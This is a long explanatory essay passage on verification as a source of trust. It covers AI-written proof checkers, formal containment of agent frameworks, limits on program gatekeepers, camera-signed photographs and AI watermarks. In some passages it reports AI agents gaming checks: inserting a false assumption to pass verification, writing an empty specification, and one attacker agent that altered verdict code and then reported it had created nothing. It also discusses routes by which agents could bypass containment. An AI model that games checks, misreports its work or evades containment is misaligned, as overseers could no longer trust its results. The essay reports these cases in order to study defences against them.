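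A tiny case shows how this works. Suppose x and y are each either true or false, and four conditions must hold:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

No choice of x and y satisfies all four conditions, and a certificate can prove this in two steps. First, x must be true, because if it were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would then fail. Second, since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, and condition 4 then fails. The certificate lists which conditions to use and in what order, so the checker never has to search. The checker can therefore be a short program, which is easier to prove correct.

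Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write the checkers and the proofs that the checkers are correct. No human read the code or the proofs, but a human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, the formal statements of what each checker must do. The system then froze each specification so that the agents implementing it could not change it. Otherwise, an agent that cannot meet a specification could weaken it instead. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to pass verification by inserting a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Freezing the specification prevents only one of the ways that verification can erode under pressure.

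Each checker also comes with a trust manifest, a list of everything that could still make its verdict wrong.

| Part that users still rely on | Lines | Why Philipp relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in the proof assistant Isabelle | 2,546 | Review by a human and by AI agents |
| Copies of them for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs | 2,538 | The same review, and comparison tests |
| Programs that read the input files, and their drivers | 7,308 | Tests and, for most, a second implementation |
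| Code that prints the verdict | 1,150 | A tool that detects any change to it |
| Tools that enforce the process | 1,357 | Tests with planted defects |
| Isabelle's kernel, the compilers and Verus's front end | Not counted | Taken as given |

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and the human had to review roughly 5,000 lines to rely on the rest. The manifest also shows that nearly 10,000 lines are neither proved correct nor read by a human.

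The checkers certified all 3,726 answers that Verus needed from its solver, z3, to verify 20 programs. Certifying them took about as long as the verification itself. Three of the programs were the checkers themselves, and Philipp or his agents had written the other 17, so the result does not predict how many answers the system could certify for other people's code. When the system cannot certify an answer, it reports only that.

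The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One widely used checker accepted a false proof because it read a number with a leading zero in base eight and so checked a different formula from the one in the file. A new solver called Sundance ignored some of the commands in its input and gave a valid proof for the wrong problem, so Philipp's own verified checker for that format accepts the proof. He concludes that a checker has to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version of it.

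Philipp tested the whole system by planting defects in it. The system caught all 44 false proofs and faulty translations, but it missed 14 of 17 defects aimed at the surrounding process, such as changes to a frozen specification, tests that checked nothing and altered code for printing verdicts. One AI agent playing the attacker changed the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. After repairs, the system stopped every defect on the list, but Philipp had written the repairs for that same list. The guards still run under the same computer account as the agents they restrict.

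Mistakes in specifications were harder to catch. The specification of the intermediate language that Verus uses failed four of its six reviews, although the system's automatic validator reported complete success every time. Reviewers found the mistakes by constructing specific false claims that the specification allowed. Another specification requires only that a checker never accept a false certificate, so a checker that secretly copied its input to an outsider could still satisfy it. Philipp concludes that only human review can find an omission like this. His AI reviewers all came from one family of models, so they may miss the same mistakes.

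### Assuming the model could do anything

The same approach can limit an agent. A language model acts on the outside world through a framework, ordinary software that receives the model's output and carries out its tool calls. The trust question is whether the agent could do serious damage. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, replace this question with a property of the framework, that it produces only effects a policy permits, regardless of the model's output. The linking assumption is that serious damage requires an effect the policy forbids.

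Moon and Varshney make no assumptions about the model's training, goals or intelligence. They represent the model in the programming language Dafny as a procedure without a body, which may return any action. Dafny's verifier must then confirm that the framework behaves properly for every possible action.

Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to €100. The agent has one possible action, pay(x), where x is a whole number of euros greater than zero. The framework keeps a running total s, which starts at 0, and treats each request as follows:

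```
if s + x ≤ 100:   send the payment, and increase s by x
otherwise:        send nothing, and leave s unchanged
```

A tester could try thousands of sequences of requests and miss one that breaks the limit, but a proof can cover every sequence. The total starts within the limit, and each request keeps it there, because the framework either sends nothing or first confirms that the total so far plus the new payment, s + x, is at most €100. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests through this interface, however capable the agent is. For example, if an agent asks for €60, €50 and €40, the framework makes the first and third payments but refuses the second, which would bring the total to €110.

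### The theorem and its two premises

A real framework is more complicated than this rule, so Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified description of the framework is safe, and then that the implementation never does anything the description does not allow. In the spending example, the description could include only the total, while the implementation stores a list of payments.

M is the description and I is the implementation. Both move in steps. In state s, the agent chooses an action a, the system produces an event e (such as a payment or a refusal), and the state becomes s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if the step is allowed. For the spending limit, the policy is that if e is a payment of x, then s + x ≤ 100.

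The theorem has two premises:

1. **Safety of the description.** For every possible sequence of actions, every step of M satisfies its policy, Π_M.
2. **Refinement.** There is a way of pairing the states and events of I with those of M such that the two starting states are a pair. Whenever I takes a step from a paired state, M can take a step with the same action, a paired event and a paired new state. If M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies its own policy, Π_I.

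The conclusion is that, however the agent chooses its actions, the implementation satisfies

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) for every step i.

In any run of the implementation, each step has a matching step of M by premise 2, and the matching steps form a run of M with the same actions. Every step of M's run is allowed by premise 1, so every step of the implementation's run is allowed too, by the last part of premise 2. For the spending limit, a list of payments pairs with the total s if the payments add up to s.

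The theorem covers only events that the formal description includes. To extend it to the outside world, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface. If that holds, every external effect satisfies the policy. But if the company's agent also has a web browser with a saved credit card, it can spend money without ever calling pay(x). The theorem remains true despite this bypass, but it doesn't stop the company from losing the money.

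### PocketFlow and the empty specification

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines with four kinds of action in the version they verified. They proved that the agent can read files only inside one chosen folder, can call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version allowed only the permitted ones. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework.

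Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, which created a risk of specifications that imposed no requirements. A model that can see a program could write a specification that describes what the program already does, and the proof would then succeed whether or not the program was safe. Moon and Varshney therefore used an information barrier, which let the model that wrote the safety property see the framework's interface and a template for the property, but not the code.

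The specification had to pass three more checks before the final proof. It had to be valid Dafny. A version of the proof with its main content removed had to fail, because a specification that an empty proof can satisfy requires nothing. A version in which a language model had inserted a plausible mistake also had to fail.

These checks missed an empty specification. Moon and Varshney tried two agent designs, each with and without the barrier. The second design read documents from an approved list, but the template only had an entry for tool calls. Without the barrier, the model identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. With no tool calls, the rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was automatically true, and the specification didn't restrict which documents the agent could read. It still passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. With the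 barrier, the model treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, so the rule did restrict it.

The barrier helped by making the model use the wrong word for the right thing, but this is a single case. Moon and Varshney also recommend checking that each rule applies to at least one situation that can actually occur. This check would catch a rule that never applies, but not one that applies and is wrong.

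The trusted base no longer includes the agent's language model, prompt or training. It still includes the policy, the pairing of states and events, the code that turns the model's text into an action, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The verifier relies on an automated solver, so errors of the kind Philipp found could produce a false pass here too. His certificates cover the solver's results for Verus, not for Dafny.

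### Harm that the proof does not exclude

Moon and Varshney restrict their method to properties of actions, events and states. Whether a message is true, deceptive or manipulative depends on its meaning, which the framework does not interpret. An agent could therefore send a convincing lie through an approved email tool. In the spending example, it could pay a fraudster €100 without violating the policy.

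The policy itself can also be wrong. Suppose the company's programmers forget to require that x be greater than zero. An agent could then record a payment of −€1,000, which brings the total to −1,000, and then make a real payment of €1,100. The total never goes above 100, so the proof still holds. The programmers wanted to limit the money leaving the account, but they specified a limit on a running total, and the two are the same only if every payment is positive. Similarly, the formal description of PocketFlow handles one step at a time, so it does not cover two payments that both pass the check before either changes the total.

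The proof's usefulness depends on how narrow the interface is. As Moon and Varshney themselves note, a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions guarantees very little if one of those actions is to run any command on the computer. Programming agents need something close to that action to be useful, so the method works for them only if someone can replace the general command with a list of narrower ones.

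Effect exclusivity is the hardest condition to meet. Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because the framework is ordinary code. This is true for requests that go through the interface, but the theorem assumes that there is no way around the interface for a more capable agent to find. Developers usually try to block such routes by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer with limited access to files and the network.

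Developers audit and test sandboxes but usually do not prove them secure. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that could give an ordinary program full control of the machine. It went unnoticed for almost a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026. Isolation is therefore an assumption that developers have to test, as the case of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face also showed. The proof about the framework narrows where developers have to look for faults, but its guarantee holds for the whole system only if the sandbox is secure.

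### Why no checker accepts every safe program

When an agent's action is to run a program it has written, the framework could try to decide in advance whether the program is safe. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines what a gatekeeper can still do by reading programs before they run.

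He gives the example of a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that was still an open problem when he wrote. In general, a gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by watching it do something forbidden, but cannot confirm that it is safe by watching it, however long it runs.

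Checking the code instead of watching it run does not remove the problem. For any sound checker, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches for the checker's approval of that same program and performs the forbidden action only if the search succeeds. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the checker never approves it. The program therefore never performs the forbidden action, so it is safe, but the checker does not approve it. Pérez-Acle proves that the program need be only slightly longer than the checker. A better checker would approve this program, but there would be another safe program that it does not approve.

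With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in a sandbox until the time is up. But a gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts.

Programs like these are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A 128-step test run caught every unsafe program whose status he could establish. But random programs are not much like the code that agents write, and an agent trying to get past the gatekeeper would not choose its program at random.

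None of this affects the spending limit, because that framework checks requests one at a time and blocks those that break the rule, without predicting what the agent will do. A checker for whole programs can also be safe if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. The Linux kernel handles certain extensions this way, admitting only those that its verifier can prove safe.

Another reply is to make the agent attach to each output a proof that it complies with the policy, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. Hasan (2026) proposes this in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* as a way around his own impossibility theorem, but the theorem is weaker than he suggests. It concerns statements that an output complies and that no short program could generate it, and formal systems cannot prove the second claim for complex outputs. A verifier can confirm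 that a payment is under €100 without proving anything about the payment record's complexity. Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all complex compliant outputs therefore does not follow, and the case for an impossibility rests on results like Pérez-Acle's.

The proposal is sound, and it is the method Philipp uses for solvers. It does not escape the impossibility result, because infinitely many safe programs will still lack a proof that the checker accepts. The gatekeeper can refuse those programs without risk, but doing so makes the agent less useful. The agent can reduce this loss by choosing to write programs that are easier to prove safe. For example, if the Goldbach program stopped after the first million even numbers, its safety would be easy to prove, because mathematicians have checked every even number in that range.

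## Photographs signed by the camera

Nobody can rerun a past event to check whether a photograph of it is accurate, the way a checker can read every line of a program. Image generators have made this a bigger problem, because a realistic picture is no longer good evidence that something happened. People who see a news photograph have to judge whether what it shows happened. Camera makers have begun to let them check something narrower, namely whether a particular device signed the pixels and what edits software has recorded since.

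The linking assumption has two parts. The device must sign only what its own sensor captured, and the sensor must have been pointing at the event, not at a picture of it. In September 2025, a Nikon camera was found to sign images that its sensor had never captured. A year later, Apple released a design that makes the first part much harder to violate, but the second can still fail because an iPhone can photograph a screen.

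### How a Content Credential works

The industry standard for signed media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organisations and individuals. The signed record is called a Content Credential, or manifest, and C2PA (2025) explains how the parts fit together.

When a press photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that follows the standard, the camera creates a manifest, which is usually stored inside the image file. The manifest contains assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions are statements about the picture, and two are required: a list of actions (here, that the camera created the picture) and a hash, which ties the manifest to this file and no other. The camera gathers the assertions into the claim and signs it with a private key.

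The signature comes with a certificate in the same format that websites use. C2PA keeps its own trust list of approved certificate authorities. Before C2PA lists a product as conforming, the manufacturer has to sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that the product meets the security requirements. These requirements are much stricter than those for the free certificates on most phishing sites.

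Certificates expire, but a photograph may be needed as evidence for decades. A time-stamping service therefore signs a statement that this exact file existed at a given moment, which keeps the manifest valid after the certificate expires. A photographer without an internet connection can add the time stamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired.

When the newspaper crops the picture, the old hash no longer matches, so the editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash. The program records the crop in this manifest, lists the original photograph as an "ingredient" and signs with its own key. In Goedecke's example, Photoshop leaves the camera's record untouched and adds its own record, signed with a key that traces back to Adobe.

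A reader's software validates the result as follows:

1. It recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the newest manifest.
2. It checks the signature on the claim.
3. It traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list.
4. It uses the time stamp to confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.
5. It may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate.

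The software can check only the newest hash against the picture, because the cropped file no longer contains all the original pixels. For the earlier history, the reader relies on the editing program, which validated the original and recorded the result.

A pass means the record is well formed, nobody has tampered with it, and the signer's certificate comes from the trust list. C2PA does not check whether the record is true. Poynter, a journalism institute, compares credentials to a nutrition label, in that they help people understand what they are looking at but do not prove that it is true.

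### What the standard does not protect against

In its threat analysis for version 2.0 of the standard, C2PA acknowledges that the standard offers no protection against someone removing the manifest completely. The cryptography reveals any change to a manifest, but a file without one looks like any ordinary image file.

Other attacks happen before the camera signs anything. C2PA describes an attacker who inserts data between the lens and the camera's processor, so that the camera signs a fake image. An attacker might also steal a signing key or trick an authority into issuing a certificate. Someone with no technical skill can photograph a television, and the camera will correctly sign the photograph.

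### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon's failure resembled C2PA's example of inserted data, except that nobody had to open the camera. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a public test version of firmware that let its Z6 III sign photographs. About a week later the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign an image it had not captured. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that his image, a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!", passed the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

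Horshack got the camera to sign the file with a genuine certificate, without breaking the cryptography. The signing function did not restrict what it accepted, so one of the camera's features could supply it with image data from elsewhere. The firmware was supposed to ensure that the camera signed only its own photographs. When it failed, the verification tool gave a false pass, reporting the file as a camera original when it was not. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should either reject unsigned images as input or refuse to sign anything made with that feature.

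Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, so no more users could install certificates. But cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Later that month Nikon told users that it was revoking every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the credentials on photographs signed with those certificates could no longer prove their origin. Genuine photographs were affected too, because a valid signature did not distinguish them from forgeries.

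Even then, validation tools kept accepting the revoked credentials. C2PA's software library could check for revocation, but the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of one open-source tool to turn it on by default, and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

The standard makes this mistake easy. C2PA recommends that the signing device look up the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, but this is optional because it requires an internet connection. A status stored when the photograph is taken also can't include a revocation three weeks later. C2PA's threat analysis says that software can validate manifests indefinitely, even if an authority later revokes the certificate. That makes sense if a camera's key is stolen after four years of honest use, because the earlier photographs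 can still be trusted. Nikon's certificates were unreliable from the first day, so the revocation had to cover every photograph signed with them, and it could protect readers only if their software checked for it.

### Signing at the sensor

On 9 September 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In a technical paper, Apple (2026) claims that a reference image is "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera", and that it dates from a known period. The claim covers what the sensor recorded, so it would be just as true of a photograph of a painting.

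A camera sensor's raw output is not a viewable picture until software reconstructs the colours, adjusts the tones and compresses the result. Signing the raw output would give people a signed file they cannot view, but if the camera signs the finished picture, any of that software could have changed it first. Apple therefore splits the process into two parts, which it compares to making a film negative and developing it.

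To make the negative, the sensor restarts in a mode that prevents its firmware from altering the pixels. It signs them immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives the data. The phone's security chip separately signs details from outside the sensor, such as the zoom setting. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds that each sensor generates its own private key in the factory and never releases it, while Apple certifies the matching public key. Sam Gregory works on trustworthy video and photography at the human rights organisation WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

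If the photographer develops the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even Apple cannot see the data they process. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone, and turn the negative into a JPEG. Apple then signs the JPEG with two algorithms, one designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Apple's paper, quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), experts can examine the server software to confirm that it does not alter the picture.

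Apple also gives an earliest and a latest possible time of capture. The phone requests a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the newest one. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels, so the photograph must be newer than the token. After the capture, the phone requests another time stamp, which sets the latest possible time. If a phone receives a token at 9:00, loses its connection, takes a picture at noon and reconnects at 17:00, the reference image shows only that the phone took the picture between 9:00 and 17:00.

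A C2PA time stamp establishes only that a file existed by a certain moment. Apple's earlier limit can expose an old photograph that someone presents as new, which the time stamp cannot do by itself.

### What Apple's design removes and what it adds

| What the viewer relies on | Nikon Z6 III, 2025 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| The device signs only its own captures | The camera's firmware | The sensor hardware |
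| Processing does not change the content | The camera's firmware | Software on Apple's servers |
| The signing key is genuine | A certificate on each camera | Apple's certification of each sensor, and Apple's own signature on the result |
| The viewer learns of a revocation | The settings of the validation tool | Revocation lists stored on the viewer's device |

The Nikon attack worked because the firmware could pass outside data to the signing function. Apple's design doesn't rely on the camera's main software to prevent this, because the sensor signs the pixels before that software receives them. Apple claims that the protection holds even if an attacker controls the phone's operating system. Gregory considers this the most reliable method of capture so far. But the system has been public for less than three months, and most of what is known about it comes from Apple.

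In return, the viewer has to rely on Apple for almost everything. Apple certifies the sensors, keeps the factory records, runs the time service and the servers, signs the pictures and decides which ones to revoke. Outside experts can inspect the server software, but they have to trust Apple that every key it certified belongs to a real sensor. A reader of Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026) objected that Apple had replaced the photographer as the one who vouches for the picture. C2PA divides these jobs among many companies. More things can then go wrong, but no single company's failure would discredit every signed photograph.

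Apple's design assumes that some forgeries will get through. Its servers use a secret AI model to give each picture a confidence score, based on whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor. If several pictures from one sensor look wrong, Apple can revoke all of that sensor's pictures. Gregory finds it defensible to keep the model secret, because publishing it would help forgers. But the secrecy also means that Apple can invalidate a correctly signed picture based on an estimate that outsiders cannot examine.

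### Photographing a screen

A genuine camera can photograph a fake picture on a screen. The sensor did capture those pixels, so the signature is valid and Apple's claim about the image is true, but the event shown never happened. A staged scene creates the same gap. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that developers raised the screen problem soon after Apple published the design.

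Apple's paper leaves this objection largely unanswered. Gregory notes that the paper does not specify whether the fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens, although specialised apps for trusted photography have done so for some time. The confidence score, as Apple describes it, would not obviously help, because it tests whether the data came from an Apple sensor, and in this case it did. Apple would need a different test that looked for signs of the screen itself. Such a test could give only a probability, and forgers could keep trying better screens until one passed.

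How much the objection matters depends on who is trying to convince whom. WITNESS began building capture tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. A signature at the sensor helps against that kind of denial. If a government claims that a journalist generated a picture with AI, she can produce the reference image. The government then has to argue that she photographed a screen or staged the scene within the recorded hours. That is still possible, but it is a more specific accusation, and other photographs or witnesses may refute it.

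The signature is weaker evidence when the picture comes from a stranger who may have forged it. As with the padlock, dishonest people can pass the check easily, because a screen is inexpensive. A signature may deter casual forgers, but it would probably not stop someone who cares about one particular picture.

### Recording edits or keeping the original

Apple's paper criticises C2PA's reliance on recorded edits, arguing that the viewer cannot detect when an attacker has compromised a program in the chain. The criticism is fair, since the viewer's software can check only the newest hash against the picture. Apple proposes instead keeping an unedited reference image beside the photographer's normal photo, so that people can compare the two and see what changed.

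The case for recording edits is that most published photographs have been edited. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that picture editors routinely crop images, adjust exposure and add captions, which changes the file's hash without making the picture less accurate. A system that accepted only untouched files would reject most honest journalism. Paquin (2025) argues more broadly that, because ordinary software now uses AI by default, asking "AI or not" is less useful than asking where a picture came from, who made it and how they changed it. An unedited original helps people see what changed, but not who changed it or with what tools. C2PA's records can also cover a video assembled from many clips, whereas Apple's feature applies to single photographs.

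C2PA is less convincing about gaps in the record. If someone edits a picture with software that does not update the credential, another program can add a new credential later. C2PA says people can still trust the picture based on the latest signer. But they then have to decide whether that company or newsroom is trustworthy, which is the kind of judgement the credential was supposed to replace.

The two approaches seem compatible. C2PA does not prescribe how manufacturers build their cameras, so Apple's complaint that credentials are added only after processing applies more to existing products than to the standard. A picture signed at the sensor could become the first ingredient in a C2PA history. Another of Schneier's readers argued that Apple could have built the system on C2PA, which would have made it work with other companies' products.

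### Who can identify the photographer

Evidence of where a photograph came from can also reveal who took it, which can endanger someone photographing soldiers or police. Gregory says his field has long worried about the link between trust in an image and the photographer's identity. He credits Apple with avoiding that link and with not collecting location data as evidence, since such data can be inaccurate as well as revealing.

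Under C2PA, photographers can leave out their names, use a pseudonym or redact sensitive statements later. But C2PA does not guarantee that personal information stays confidential, and the World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA records are designed for any compatible system to read, analyse and exchange. A certificate unique to one camera may also link all of that camera's pictures, even if none includes a name.

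People who view pictures face risks too. A manifest can refer to data on a remote server, and whoever runs the server can then see the IP addresses of people who open the picture. C2PA warns that this could endanger lives in countries that prosecute people for viewing certain material. Apple's devices avoid this problem when they check for revocation because they use a list already on the device, which lets them check a picture without revealing which one it is.

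Apple puts the same signature on every reference image, so an outside observer cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Schneier, a well-known writer on security, reported that the system can verify that several pictures came from one iPhone, but one of his readers corrected him by quoting Apple's paper.

Unlike an outside observer, Apple can link pictures to the sensor that took them, because its revocation service has to keep a private record of which sensor took which picture to revoke all the pictures from one sensor. The service never receives the pictures themselves, but the photographer still depends on Apple to keep the record private. Apple needs to be able to revoke pictures in case of a failure like Nikon's, but revocation could also make genuine photographs look unreliable. One of Schneier's readers worried that someone could have a journalist's phone declared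 compromised to invalidate her evidence.

Photographers also have to be careful with the negative. According to Apple's instructions, which another reader quoted on Schneier's blog, an undeveloped photo may contain the phone's serial number and parts of the scene outside the zoomed frame. Gregory says the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos after development and erases it 30 days later unless the photographer restores it.

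### Whether credentials reach the viewer

Credentials are useful only if they are still attached when someone sees the picture. *C2PA Investigations*, a September 2025 blog post, describes how hard it was to find even one online photograph that had been created and processed with commercial products and still had its credentials. It attributes this to social media and professional publishing software, which routinely strip such data. This was one person's search, but C2PA also acknowledges that removal is routine. Social networks also resize and compress pictures, which changes the file, so the original credential would fail validation even if the network kept it. The network would have to sign a new manifest that recorded the change.

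Social networks also have a good reason to strip data, because it may reveal things users did not mean to publish. According to the blog post, stripping is arguably the right default for social media, though news publishers would probably want to keep the credentials. A network that wanted to protect users' privacy and preserve credentials would have to decide which parts of a manifest to keep.

C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Software can then find the copy through an invisible watermark in the picture or through a fingerprint, a value computed from the content that stays similar after resizing. Similar pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review any match. This method can restore a credential that a website removed by accident, but only if someone stored a copy and the reader's software looks for it.

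More companies now use the standard. Gregory names Google, OpenAI and TikTok, and Google has built it into the camera of its Pixel phones. Apple displays reference images in its Photos app, and Apple (2026) announced that developers could add the same function to other apps. Even with both kinds of support, a credential may not survive the route from a photographer through a newsroom and a social network to a reader.

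Few photographs carry credentials, so a missing one is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. Chrome can warn about pages without HTTPS because they are now rare, but a photo app that warned about every picture without a credential would mostly flag genuine photographs, and people would soon ignore the warnings. Until credentials are far more common, a forger can publish a picture without one instead of having to defeat the camera's signature.

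## Marks that identify AI-generated content

Cameras that sign their pictures help people identify genuine photographs. AI-generated content can also be marked, and the European Union has required companies to mark what their AI systems generate since August 2026. The trust question is whether a picture or text is deceptive, and the checkable property is whether it carries a mark from an AI generator. The mark is good evidence of deception only if deceptive content comes from generators that add marks, the marks survive until someone checks, and honest content mostly lacks them. Deceivers can use generators that don't add marks, or remove the marks before anyone checks. Honest people also use generators that add marks, so much honest content carries them too.

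### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" and the choice hardly matters to readers. A watermark uses a secret key to steer many such choices, so that anyone with the key can later recognise the pattern.

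Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a version that is easy to analyse. Before each token, the system picks a random-looking part of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, and the model slightly favours them. A detector works out which tokens in a passage were green, counts them and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens in the passage, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step, and g is the number of green tokens the detector counts. Someone who writes without the key uses green tokens only by chance, so the expected count is γT. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around γT, so z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

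Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector finds 130 green tokens. An unmarked passage would have about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07, so z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 70,000 unmarked passages would score this high, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

The probability that a person wrote this particular passage differs from that figure because it also depends on how common marked text is. A test of a million unmarked essays should produce about a dozen that reach 4.2. The calculation also assumes that the tokens are independent, which is false for a passage that repeats a phrase, because each repeat can add the same green tokens again. Even a correct detection shows only that a system with this key probably chose many of the words. The passage may still be true, and the person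 who requested it may have had a good reason.

The score depends heavily on length and editing. The table assumes the model picks green tokens 65% of the time, as in the example, and people pick them 50% of the time.

| Passage | Tokens (T) | Expected green tokens (g) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked text | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Shorter marked text | 100 | 65 | 3.0 |
| Marked text after a person replaces half the tokens | 200 | 115 | 2.1 |
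| Marked text with 200 tokens of human writing added | 400 | 230 | 3.0 |
| Human text in which the model chose 20 tokens | 200 | 103 | 0.4 |

Real edits can do more damage than this. The preceding words help determine which tokens are green, so changing one word can also change whether the next few tokens count as green. Light help from a model, as in the last row, is almost undetectable in a short text. A text with the same share of model-chosen words would need about 20,000 tokens to reach 4.2.

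Favouring green tokens slightly changes how the model writes. Anthropic and OpenAI use methods meant to avoid this. OpenAI says that at each step its watermark, textGrain, prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's original ones, and uses the key to select a set. If two words are equally likely, one set might favour the first by 70 to 30 and another might favour the second by the same margin. Each word still appears half the time overall, but a detector with the key can identify which word was favoured at each step. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, in which the key and the last few words replace the usual random number generator.

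All these methods work only when the model can choose between several words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark has nothing to influence. The same is true of sums, most computer code and text that the model copies word for word.

### How often detectors find the mark

Detection rates vary widely with the kind of text. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested a watermark that leaves the model's average word choices unchanged. When two models were continuing a text, the detector could recognise the watermark from 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40–50% of them. When the model Alpaca-7B was answering typical user instructions, the detector recognised only about 25% of responses, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. Those responses had a median length of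 around 100 tokens. Some automated paraphrasing weakened the watermark further.

OpenAI's more recent test used 500 English prompts on varied topics, translated into the other 23 official EU languages. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in between 42.2% of texts (Romanian) and 69.0% (Spanish). Even in Spanish it missed almost a third of the marked texts, and OpenAI does not mention that anyone had edited them. OpenAI then raised the detection rate for the weaker languages by strengthening the watermark. Anthropic has described its own watermark without giving detection rates.

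Images offer more room for a mark because a picture has many thousands of pixels and viewers do not notice tiny changes to them. Google DeepMind's SynthID, which OpenAI also uses, spreads an invisible signal through the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that such a signal can survive a screenshot, which removes signed C2PA metadata. Heavy cropping, added noise or compression can still make the signal undetectable. The announcement gives no survival rates, so outsiders cannot judge how much damage the mark can withstand.

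### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in Paul Friedl's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The technical solutions they use must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

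The rule applies based on where content came from, not whether it deceives anyone. A birthday card cartoon and a fake photograph of a minister need the same kind of mark, which may be invisible to people. Article 50(4) covers visible labels and requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems, to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that an article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label.

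According to the European Commission, the marking duty does not cover source code, short sequences of symbols, output that only machines will process, or systems that assist with standard editing.

The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Both dates have passed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

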